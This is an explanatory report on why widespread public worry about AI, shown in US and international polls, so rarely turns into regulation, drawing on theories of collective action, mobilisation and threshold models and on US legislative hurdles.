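# Public concern about AI risk and political change: why awareness often does not become policy

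## The steps from public concern to a new law

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising images. People worry about it for different reasons. Some fear for their jobs, or object to the electricity that data centres (warehouses of computers that run AI) draw from the local grid. Others worry about fraud, surveillance, or a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. Some, including a number of leading AI researchers, worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future.

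In the United States, Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports polling in which 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Majorities in many other countries also tell pollsters that they are worried and want regulation. Binding rules have nevertheless come slowly, and in some places not at all. Scholars of public opinion, protest and lobbying had studied this gap between public concern and law on other issues for decades before AI became a political issue.

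A simplified sequence helps to locate where the process breaks down. A person worries about AI, ranks that worry above others, and acts on it. Other people join, and the group organises. Legislators notice and pass a law, and officials enforce it. Real cases rarely follow this order exactly. A legislature may regulate before anyone has marched, and a new law may set off more organising. The remedy depends on which step failed. Better information, for example, is of little use to people who are already worried but have never been invited to a meeting.

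### Worry, priority and action

Concern means being worried about something when asked, whatever priority one gives it. People may not be concerned about a risk because they have not heard of it or do not believe in it, and researchers find this out mainly through opinion surveys and experiments with different messages. Concern is also easy to express, since a survey respondent can report being worried about AI, crime, inflation and the climate without having to choose among them.

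Salience, meaning how high people rank an issue in importance, is harder to achieve. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites figures showing that 46 percent of American voters view AI negatively and 26 percent view it positively. Yet at the time of writing, in 2026, AI was not on the polling firm Gallup's list of the issues that Americans considered most important. McGuire predicts that it will be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election. Polls can also record concerns related to AI under other labels. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" in 2026, feeding anxieties about the economy. A voter thinking of an electricity bill that a nearby data centre has helped to push up might name the cost of living as the top problem, and the poll would not count that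 as concern about AI. Low salience in surveys is therefore evidence of low priority, though it may understate how much AI matters to people's votes.

The next step is mobilisation, in which people act politically on a view they hold by signing, calling, marching, donating or voting. Most people drop out at this step. In a 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema divided mobilisation into four stages: a person has to sympathise with the movement, then be targeted for recruitment, then feel motivated to take part, and finally overcome practical barriers such as illness or work. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports that 74 percent of the sample opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in their country, and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against it. If every marcher was an opponent, about one in 18 opponents took part.

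To go to the march, sympathisers needed contact with the movement, acquaintances who also meant to go, and a belief that the march would have some effect. Few had to think it would stop the missiles, as long as they thought it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race.

People also drop out of much easier actions. Oegema and Klandermans later followed a petition against the same missiles. *Micromobilization* reports that 18.2 percent of those who intended to sign had changed their minds several months later, and that 14.8 percent of the remainder never signed. In total, about three in ten people who had intended to sign did not. Weak commitment was part of the reason in both groups. Those who changed their minds also lacked support from the people around them, and those who still intended to sign but never did had little contact with anyone who signed.

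An American case shows some of the reasons people give for not joining a cause they support. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when more than 150,000 people temporarily evacuated, local residents founded an organisation to keep the plant closed and monitor the clean-up. Only 13 percent of the residents who shared those aims took part in its activities. When the sociologists Walsh and Warland asked the rest why they had not, 26 percent said they had not known that the organisation existed, and another 8 percent said they had never been invited. Family and personal preoccupations accounted for 18 percent. Only 5 percent said that others could do the job, which is the answer closest to free riding (enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it), but people may be reluctant to give that answer. On these figures, at least a third of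 the inaction came from a failure of recruitment that had little to do with the residents' motives.

Others usually join only if someone asks them, and it matters who asks. In the Dutch study, friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence on who planned to march than approaches from peace organisations did. This step fails when each person waits for the others, or when people don't know that others agree with them. Formal models of collective action and studies of who attends protests both cover this step. Research cited in *Micromobilization* finds that those who respond to an appeal tend to be a cause's more privileged supporters, so a legislator who judges public feeling by letters and visitors may get a skewed picture.

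A crowd then has to become an organisation, with money, meeting places and people who will still be there next year. The civil rights movement in the American South is the classic example. Early groups such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People could not set off widespread protest because they lacked a mass base in Black communities. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 had one because local clergy led it through their churches. Church finance committees collected money for the movement, and regular services became mass meetings, where people also heard news that local radio and television would not carry. The best evidence on this step comes from histories of earlier movements and records of present-day campaigns. An open question for any campaign about AI is which existing institution could fill the role the churches did.

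### From organisation to enforcement

Legislators may fail to notice a concern because they hear little about it, the press has stopped covering it, or lobbyists describe it differently. Researchers study this step by counting news stories, hearings and bills. By that measure, American legislators have noticed AI. State lawmakers alone introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to McGuire, ranging from simple disclosure rules to moratoriums on new data centres. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, though. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) treat a high place on the agenda of the US Congress as an intermediate step that they expect to make a desired law more likely but not certain. They also observe that earlier research on movements had looked almost exclusively at whether the law passed, an approach that treats a campaign that nearly succeeded the same as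 one nobody heard of.

A bill can fail because it lacks votes, because it is vetoed, or because opponents organise too. Saeed (2009), in *Conceptualising Success and Failure for Social Movements*, argues that when a movement mobilises, one consequence is that its opponents do too, and that any judgement of the movement's success should include this. The most important evidence on this step comes from statistical studies that compare what the public wants with what governments do over many issues, and from lobbying and campaign-finance records, which show who worked against a bill and what they spent.

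Enforcement is the step that outsiders most easily forget. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed the registration and literacy requirements that had kept many Black Americans from voting. But Saeed cites Loewen's study of the 1971 elections, in which White poll watchers skimmed off a small share of the Black vote in majority-Black districts and so contributed to disappointing results for Black candidates. The civil rights movement recognised early that passing laws was not enough, and used the new laws mainly to mobilise further. For AI, the evidence of enforcement would be inspections, fines, court cases and changes in what companies release, all of which take years to build up.

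### What counts as political change

Political change can mean at least four things: a place on the agenda, a new law, enforcement of that law, or a change in how companies behave. People who disagree about whether public pressure works often have different ones in mind. The political scientist Paul Schumaker drew up a finer scale for what governments do, which Saeed illustrates with examples. Campaigners gain access when they testify at a hearing, reach the agenda when a legislator introduces the bill they want, and obtain a policy when the legislature adopts it. They achieve output when officials enforce the law as the campaigners wanted, and impact when the law has its intended effect.

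The sociologist William Gamson distinguished two kinds of success for protest groups, and most later work starts from this distinction. In *The Strategy of Social Protest*, he examined 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. A group won acceptance if others recognised it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and it won new advantages if those people got the gains it sought for them. A group could achieve both, only one, or neither, which gives four possible outcomes.

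| | Acceptance | No acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Many new advantages** | Full response | Pre-emption |
| **No new advantages** | Co-optation | Collapse |

A group whose leaders are invited to every hearing but obtain no law has been co-opted, in Gamson's sense. Pre-emption is the reverse, where the authorities grant the demands but ignore the people who made them. (American lawyers use the same word, usually without the hyphen, for a national law overriding state laws on the same subject.) Scholars dispute whether acceptance alone counts as success. Gamson thought it did, as Goldstone (2004) notes, even for a movement that had achieved none of its explicit policy goals. Edwin Amenta and colleagues gave more weight to the gains, since acceptance need not lead to a solution, and preferred a continuum to Gamson's four categories. Amenta's objection seems right for the question of whether concern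 becomes policy, though acceptance still matters as a sign that a campaign has got part of the way.

Schumaker's scale does not cover company conduct, because firms can change it without any law. The clearest recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, which the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed with the president in September 2026. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The firms promised internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that none of this creates a new regulatory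 requirement, and the Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until those dates have passed, it is too early to count the accord as more than a promise to change conduct.

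Even when a movement makes a clear gain, the cause can be uncertain. Some theorists hold that movements grow when politics is already shifting, so a large protest is a sign of coming change but contributes little to it. A victory can also look different ten years later. Saeed gives the example of the Narmada Bachao Andolan, an Indian movement against a large dam, which persuaded the World Bank that the project was harmful. The Bank then withdrew, which removed the outside pressure that had restrained the Indian government. India's Supreme Court eventually approved the dam.

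### The American hurdles

Much of the evidence on AI comes from the United States, where a bill can have majority support among the public and in Congress and still fail. In the Senate, the upper house of Congress, members can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* adds that opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself. The best-known exception is budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass certain bills on taxes and spending, as Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* explains. The president can veto a bill that passes both houses, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

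States also make their own laws, which their governors can veto. A state AI law binds companies that do business there unless a valid federal law preempts it or a court strikes it down. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that it treated as burdensome. The order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and directed officials to seek limits on some federal funding for states that had them. But an executive order cannot substitute for a statute. Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* advised companies that a national policy would need action by Congress and that state laws still applied in the meantime. Preemption therefore faces the same 60-vote hurdle as regulation, and states remain free to act while Congress is divided.

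### A short timeline

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **May 2023:** AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
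- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget reconciliation bill.
- **August 2025:** AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates), which had raised $125 million by the time of GZERO Media's report in 2026.
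- **September 2026:** President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House accord.
- **November 2026:** American voters elected a new Congress, with Democrats winning both houses.

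## Models of why people who agree do not act

The best-known theory of political inaction, by the economist Mancur Olson, starts from free riding, though few of the inactive sympathisers near Three Mile Island gave that as their reason. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group who share an interest usually will not organise to pursue it, even if all of them are rational and agree completely on the goal and how to reach it. He was attacking the common assumption that groups pursue shared interests much as individuals pursue private ones.

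### Why each leaves it to the others

A law, a tariff or a higher union wage reaches everyone in the group that wanted it, including those who did nothing to get it. Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can feasibly withhold it from people who do not pay. Olson assumes that any goal a group shares is a public good for that group, and that contributing takes each member money or time. He also assumes that in a large group one contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result, so the other members will not react if one person stops paying. Finally, he assumes that people choose effective means to their ends.

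Each member then does best by leaving the work to others. If enough others contribute, the member benefits from the law anyway, and if too few do, one more contribution would not have saved it. Every member can reason this way, so the group may not get the law. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed but each does better by not contributing. Olson cited taxation as evidence. States can appeal to patriotism and a shared culture, and they provide law and order that everyone needs, yet no major state in modern history had funded itself through voluntary contributions.

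Group size matters because it sets each member's share of the gain. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains by paying the whole cost alone if F is greater than C/V. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged" and expected it to get the good. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would pay the whole cost alone, but there are few enough members to notice who is paying, and the group may or may not get the good. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices a missing contribution. It also costs more to organise, and it doesn't get the good without outside inducement.

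Olson explained the existence of most large organisations by selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. Big trade unions relied on compulsory membership. The American Medical Association helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89 percent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. The American Farm Bureau Federation controlled insurance companies and other businesses that mostly served its members. Its membership rose from 163,000 in 1933 to more than 1.5 million in the 1950s, and it seems to have grown fast even when polls and elections suggested that its policies were least popular. Olson argued that the lobbying power of such organisations was a by-product of the services they sold.

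Friendship and respect can also act as selective incentives, though mainly among people who know one another. A large group can use them if it is a federation of small groups, as the Montgomery churches were in 1955. A campaign about AI that offers its supporters only the chance of a better law gives them no comparable incentive to act.

### A law that ten million people want

The incentives can be lopsided, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a law on AI would be worth 1,000 dollars to each of 10 million people and would cost five firms 1 billion dollars each. The public would gain 10 billion dollars, twice what the firms would lose. Suppose also that every 100 million dollars either side spends on lobbying and advertising shifts the law's chance of passing by 50 percentage points.

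| | One citizen | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the law | Gains 1,000 dollars | Loses 1 billion dollars |
| Contribution | 50 dollars | 10 million dollars |
| Shift in the law's chance | 0.000025 points | 5 points |
| Expected return to the contributor | 0.00025 dollars | 50 million dollars |

The firm gets back five times what it spent, while the citizen gets back a fortieth of a cent. Yet if all 10 million citizens gave 10 dollars each, they would raise the law's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, and each would gain an expected 500 dollars.

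The five firms also have a free-rider problem, since a firm that spends 10 million dollars on lobbying saves each of its four rivals an expected 50 million. Each firm would like another to pay, but would still profit by paying alone, because it bears a fifth of the industry's losses and lobbying at this price is profitable for any firm that bears more than a twenty-fifth. A citizen would profit by paying alone only if they received more than a fiftieth of the public's gain, and each citizen receives one ten-millionth.

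Olson thought this explained why business had so many lobbies. In an official index from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 lobbying organisations represented business, and many trade associations had fewer than 20 members. Theories of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it, build on the same asymmetry. However, Olson observed that single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while the wider business community, itself a large latent group, failed to stop social-welfare laws. If he was right, AI companies should do best on narrow provisions that few outsiders follow, and worse once an issue divides the whole country.

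### Why some people act anyway

The citizen in the example counts only her own 1,000 dollars, but Olson believed that his conclusion held for unselfish people too. He argued that a rational altruist would not waste effort on something with no perceptible effect, and he compared such effort to trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan gave a convincing answer in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). As the number of voters grows, the chance that one vote decides the election falls, but the number of people the result affects rises at about the same rate. These changes roughly cancel out, so a voter who cares even a little about other people can have good reason to vote in a very large election. An imperceptible effect can be a tiny chance of a very big one. In the example, the citizen's 50 dollars raise the law's chance of passing by one in four million.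 Since the public would gain 10 billion dollars from the law, her contribution is worth an expected 2,500 dollars to the public. Subtracting the firms' expected losses still leaves 1,250 dollars. If she values a stranger's dollar at two cents of her own, the public's expected gain alone covers her cost.

This helps to explain why committed minorities act. It also raises the question of why most people do nothing, since they presumably care about strangers at least that much. Some may doubt, sometimes reasonably, that their money has any effect. If 100 million dollars raised the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point instead of 50, the same 50 dollars would do only 25 dollars of good. Others have better uses for their charity, or nobody has asked them.

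Olson allowed for an exception that bears on existential risk. If followers of a movement expect an immense or infinite benefit, he wrote, even a minute share of it could exceed what each of them contributes. But saving the citizen's own life would not be a large enough benefit. If the law were certain to save her life, and she valued it at 10 million dollars, her 50-dollar donation would bring her an expected return of 2.50 dollars. Fear for oneself is therefore a weak reason to donate even when the danger is death, and a campaign about extinction has to rely mostly on people's concern for others. Olson also suggested that people may not consider the effort involved in very easy acts, such as voting or signing a petition. That would explain why a cause can collect signatures far more easily than dues.

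### When a large group has the advantage

Olson's claim that larger groups do worse has met serious objections. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that the effect of size depends on whether the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. If it does, as with a dinner, larger groups will act less often. But a law costs roughly the same to pass whether it protects one million people or ten million. In such cases, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to contain a critical mass, a small set of unusually interested and well-resourced people who can do much of the work.

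Suppose that one citizen in 10,000 would give 50,000 dollars. A population of 10 million would then have 1,000 donors giving 50 million dollars in total, as much as the five firms spend at 10 million each. A town of 10,000 would have one such donor. The average citizen's incentive has not changed, so a theory based on typical members can fail to predict what a large group is able to do. However, a campaign funded by 1,000 rich people may end up asking for what those donors want.

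Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, reached a similar result by modelling how the burden of lobbying rises with each person's effort. If it rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups are more effective even when their members have to divide the prize among themselves. For example, if one unit of effort is a burden of 1 and ten units from the same person are a burden of 100, ten people supplying one unit each bear a total burden of only 10. Time works somewhat like this, since one phone call to a legislator is easy and a tenth is hard. The burden of giving money rises much less steeply, especially for a rich firm. In the model, large groups therefore have a greater advantage in contests that depend on calls, visits and votes than in contests that depend on advertising.

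Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, started from evidence that people cooperate more than Olson's theory predicts. Ostrom recounts that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory games where players can keep their money or pay it into a shared pot, they commonly put in 40 to 60 percent of their money at the start, though a purely selfish player would put in nothing. Contributions usually fall in later rounds, but they rise again when players can talk face to face or fine those who hold back.

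Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no one could send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official enforced the rule and kept half of the fines. The fines were a selective incentive that the villagers had created themselves, which Mancur Olson thought a large group would struggle to do. Törbel's residents were few enough to watch one another, which ten million supporters of an AI law could not do. Ostrom's evidence therefore suggests building local groups in which members notice who turns up.

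### Waiting for others to go first

Many of the players in these experiments are conditional cooperators, people who contribute if they expect others to. The order in which people decide can then determine how many contribute. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. He used riots as his example, but meant the model to also cover strikes, voting and the spread of new technologies.

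In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. The two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow. An observer would probably call the first crowd radical and the second one peaceful, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

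In Granovetter's model, F(x) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter showed that sudden jumps do not depend on his artificial row of thresholds. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people join when the spread (the standard deviation) is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone joins when it is slightly above.

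Friendship also changes the result. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent will stay out if 48 of 100 people have joined. But suppose this person has 20 friends among the 100, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The weighted share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins. This could explain the influence of friends and relatives in the Dutch peace movement.

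Real people don't follow a threshold exactly, and their deviations can determine whether a group mobilises. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a spread of 12.2. When everyone kept strictly to their thresholds, a quarter of the groups of 100 mobilised almost completely and the rest stalled. When people occasionally joined too early or dropped out by mistake, at an average rate of about 3 percent, all the groups mobilised within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed ten rounds, because they had more chances for someone to act out of turn, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. A large movement may therefore depend less on one missing person than the original example suggests, if interest is strong and people have time.

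In both versions, inaction is poor evidence of indifference. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which every member would act as soon as one other person did. If nobody will go first, and nobody acts by mistake, the group never acts. For the same reason, a sudden wave of protest about AI would not prove that opinion had just changed.

### Hidden preferences

A threshold model assumes that people can see what others do, though they may not know what others think. The economist Timur Kuran built his theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) on this gap between public behaviour and private opinion. He used the term preference falsification for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. In his model, people weigh the discomfort of hiding their views against the penalty for expressing them, and the penalty shrinks as more people speak out. Private discontent can grow for years,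 lowering one threshold after another, while public behaviour hardly changes. Then a small event brings out a few people, which makes it safer for others to join them, and the opposition seems to arise without warning. Macy and Evtushenko note that scholars have used this idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were so surprising.

Kuran recognised a weakness in his theory. After a revolution, people have a reason to claim they had always opposed the old government, so it is hard to establish what they had privately wanted.

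Pluralistic ignorance, a related state in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not, can occur without any penalty for speaking. Surveys can measure this error, and publishing an accurate poll might correct it, but a poll would do little for someone who expects to lose a job for speaking. In a democracy, ordinary citizens risk little by telling a pollster that AI worries them, so Kuran's theory is more likely to fit an employee of an AI company, or a legislator who fears that the industry will fund an opponent.

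### Does another supporter help or discourage me?

In Olson's model, contributions are substitutes, meaning that people are less likely to contribute when others do, whereas in Granovetter's model of riots they are complements, meaning that people are more likely to join when others do.

One cause of inaction is how effort turns into results. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, compared two cases. With diminishing returns, each contribution adds less than the one before. The first ten letters may alert a legislator to a problem, but the thousandth adds almost nothing, so a supporter who hears that 999 people have written can reasonably decide not to write. A critical mass then tends to provide the collective good while everyone else does nothing. With increasing returns, each contribution adds more than the one before. A strike by a tenth of the workforce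 may fail completely, and 59 votes for a US Senate bill can fail to overcome a filibuster when one more would succeed. Here the critical mass makes the early contributions, which achieve little by themselves, and so brings in the rest. Oliver (2004) told her students that this case has no free-rider problem, though that is true only once someone has started the action.

With diminishing returns, the total contributed is greatest when the least interested people contribute first, according to *Critical Mass Theory*, a summary of this research. Keen supporters will still add to what lukewarm ones have given, but lukewarm supporters see little left to gain once the keen have supplied most of what the group needs. Everyone therefore has a reason to look less interested than they are. With increasing returns, the problem is getting started, and a contract can solve it, such as a pledge that binds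 nobody until enough people have signed. Olson doubted that such pledges could work in a large group, because each member would expect to enjoy the benefit without signing. His objection is strong when a campaign can succeed without any one member, but much weaker when it achieves nothing below a fixed number of participants.

Personal risk is another reason people who agree do not act. Granovetter noted that the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, and that being one of only a few strikers is dangerous. A crowd can make joining safer while also making each extra person less necessary, and theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger. Experiments on protest turnout have found that expecting others to join makes people less likely to join in some places and more likely in others. Oliver concluded in *Formal Models of Collective Action* (1993) that no single model can capture every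 type of collective action. An organiser who announces that a march will be huge is assuming that the prospect of a large crowd attracts people, and could lose supporters if that assumption is wrong.

### A persuaded government and its rivals

Even if the public overcomes these obstacles and convinces its government, the government faces its own collective action problem, because other states share the benefits of its restraint. In an appendix he added in 1971, Olson noted that governments tend to provide too little of any good whose benefits go largely to people in other countries. If the United States slowed a dangerous kind of AI, it would bear most of the immediate burden, while about 96 percent of the people it protected would live elsewhere.

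Opponents of regulation often argue that others will build the technology anyway. They reason that if a rival state will develop advanced AI regardless, restraint will not prevent the danger. It will only give the rival an economic and military advantage, and perhaps leave the technology with a less careful developer. Companies make the same argument about their competitors. A national law addresses this concern for domestic competitors, because it binds them all, but not for foreign ones.

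Whether the argument succeeds depends on what a state gains by racing. In the table below, higher numbers are better for the state. The right-hand column subtracts 3 from every outcome in which anyone races, to represent a danger that crosses borders.

| Outcome for one state | If racing is safe | If racing endangers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 6 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
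| Both race | 3 | 0 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | −2 |

If racing is safe, states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If racing endangers everyone, a state does better by holding back when its rival does (4) than by racing alone (3). But a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race (0 rather than −2), so each side needs evidence that the other will hold back. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) makes the related argument that people too readily assume an arms race when winning might bring no benefit. Governments may also disagree about the danger. If one believes that racing endangers everyone (the right-hand column) and its rival believes that racing is safe (the left), the rival will race.

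Another reply is that a rival's pace depends partly on the leading country's. Rivals copy the leader's published methods, hire people it trained and race partly because it does, so its restraint may slow them too. Restraint gains less time when rivals are closer behind.

States have also solved such problems before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. This was a selective incentive applied to governments. Only a few states can currently build the most advanced AI systems, and each can notice to some extent what the others do, so they are more like Olson's intermediate group than his latent one. Inspectors could count the specialised chips in the big data centres that the largest training runs need. But software is easy to copy, and more efficient methods could let a state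 hide more of its work.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams could move faster by skimping on safety. They found that the danger could increase as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. An inspection would ease the pressure to race if it confirmed that a rival was showing restraint, but might add to it if it revealed that the rival was close behind.

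The argument from international competition applies much more strongly to some laws than to others. A country that halted advanced AI development unilaterally could lose its lead. A duty to report accidents, protect whistleblowers or test a system before release puts far less of that lead at risk, and mostly protects the country's own residents. A legislator who rejects such a duty because a rival is racing would have to show that the duty slows development enough to matter.

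## What opinion surveys show about concern and priority

Mancur Olson's theory is about people who already agree on a goal. Most Americans agree at least loosely about AI, in that they are uneasy about it and want more regulation. Far fewer rank AI among the most important issues, although that number tripled between December 2025 and October 2026.

### How many people are worried

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 respondents were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. The concerned share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of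 ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of that figure since. On this measure, Americans as a whole are no more worried than they were in 2023, despite three more years of warnings and new products.

The total combines opposite trends in the two parties. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans. The parties were almost level in 2025 and have since begun to diverge. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change, while concern among moderates in both parties has hardly changed.

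Worry can also fall. In a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 40 percent of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

Questions about particular harms produce larger majorities. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos online survey of 4,446 US adults, 71 percent said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent worried that people would use it to stir up political chaos, according to Newsmax's *71% Fear AI Will Permanently Take Workers' Jobs* (2025), which carried the Reuters story. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too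 fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The level of concern in any one poll is less reliable than the trend within a series. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that 36 percent of Americans surveyed in August and September 2025 were more excited than concerned about AI, and 33 percent were more concerned than excited. Pew had found 10 and 50 percent, respectively, that June. Opinion can't have changed that much in three months, so the gap must come mostly from how the two organisations worded their questions and recruited their respondents.

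Adding up answer options can mislead too. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 percent of 1,509 US adults were concerned about this in mid-2025, but that total includes 27 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Excluding them lowers the total to 58 percent.

Public concern about losing control of AI has been steady, at around 60 percent in various polls, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The paper was written partly by staff of the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI. It is a better guide than a claim in circulation that Seismic found such concern falling from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The paper argues that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people, so a halving of concern would have been excellent evidence for its case, but it does not report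 one. Seismic's fieldwork also took place in a single month, June 2025, so a two-year fall would require a comparison with an earlier poll, and a difference in wording could easily produce a gap of that size. American results since then are closer to the paper's figure. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters from early March 2026, 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

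### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI in a 25-country comparison by Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. Longterm Wiki's summary of the results lists the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece as the most concerned countries. South Korea was the least concerned, with 16 percent more concerned than excited.

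In an Ipsos survey, three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Policy Magazine's *The World is Worried About AI* suggests that people in poorer countries expect AI to improve access to health care and finance, while those in richer ones associate it with lost jobs and disinformation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed. A campaign that assumes people everywhere are as anxious about AI as Americans will be wrong in much of Asia and Africa.

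### How many want regulation

Support for regulating AI is broader than worry about it. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises American progressives, found in October 2026 that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports majorities for more regulation among Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and even people who said they loved the technology (57 percent).

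This support dates back to at least 2023. In July of that year, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters. They backed a federal agency to regulate AI by 56 percent to 14, and 72 percent preferred to slow AI development. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) also cites a 2023 KPMG study in which 71 percent of people across 17 countries called AI regulation necessary. A lack of general public support therefore cannot explain why the US Congress had passed so little AI legislation by 2026.

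In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) separate support for regulation from preferences about its content. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how strongly respondents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

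The respondents then compared pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. People chose safety proposals roughly 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong.

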